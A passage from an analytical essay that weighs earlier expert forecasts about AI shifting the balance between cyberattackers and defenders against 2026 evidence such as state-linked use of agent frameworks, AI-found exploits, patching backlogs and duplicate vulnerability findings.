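His claim about high-value targets has held up less well. State-linked groups such as Vapor Panda used ARTEX against such targets with some success, and CISA said in November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent frameworks at federal agencies and critical infrastructure. These cases don't prove that AI made advanced groups more effective, because people still did important parts of the work. But Maschmeyer thought automation would probably make such groups less effective, and the groups evidently disagree. He also expected models to struggle with original exploits, which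 is hard to maintain after the results of Mythos Preview and Astra.

He argues that the technology favours defence, but that attackers may still win if patching doesn't speed up. It did not speed up in 2026, and the Glasswing backlog is close to the situation he had in mind.

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that skill used to limit who could do damage, and that the long training behind it also taught people professional norms. AI lets people carry out attacks without that skill, so he expects more attackers who have neither the training nor the norms. He doubts that safeguards on commercial models will help for long, because open models spread without them. Developers can't simply leave the dangerous knowledge out of models either, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.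 He recommends using AI for defence, and expects the world to become more volatile.

The spread of ARTEX and the popularity of DeepSeek's models among its users support much of this. But AISI's measurements and Hacktron's PHP test contradict Schneier's further claim that smaller open models, especially in groups, are just as good as frontier ones. The best-documented attackers of 2026 seem to have had at least moderate skill, so the flood of unskilled attackers remains a prediction.

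Lohn lists 44 ways in which AI could shift the balance, some towards each side, but does not pick an overall winner. This forecast is the hardest of the three to refute. It also fits the evidence best, because AI has helped some defenders and hindered others. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in its own browser, while curl's maintainer had to spend time rejecting reports it had helped produce.

The strongest reason for optimism is that a fix can remove a flaw for good. Three teams found the PHP flaws independently, and Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 of its 7,349 public findings as duplicates. If searchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers will probably find many of them too, so each fix removes a flaw they could have used. This overlap also makes each month that a flaw waits for a fix more dangerous. Jake Williams, a security expert at Hunter Strategy, expects more old flaws to surface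 but says "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". His view is plausible for old code, as long as developers don't add new flaws faster than they remove old ones.

Small organisations may not have to do all this themselves. Maschmeyer expects them to suffer because they can't afford advanced defences, but Cloudflare's free customers got protection from the PHP exploits without buying anything or knowing the flaws existed. No company is in a position to do the same for a school that runs an old print server directly on the internet.
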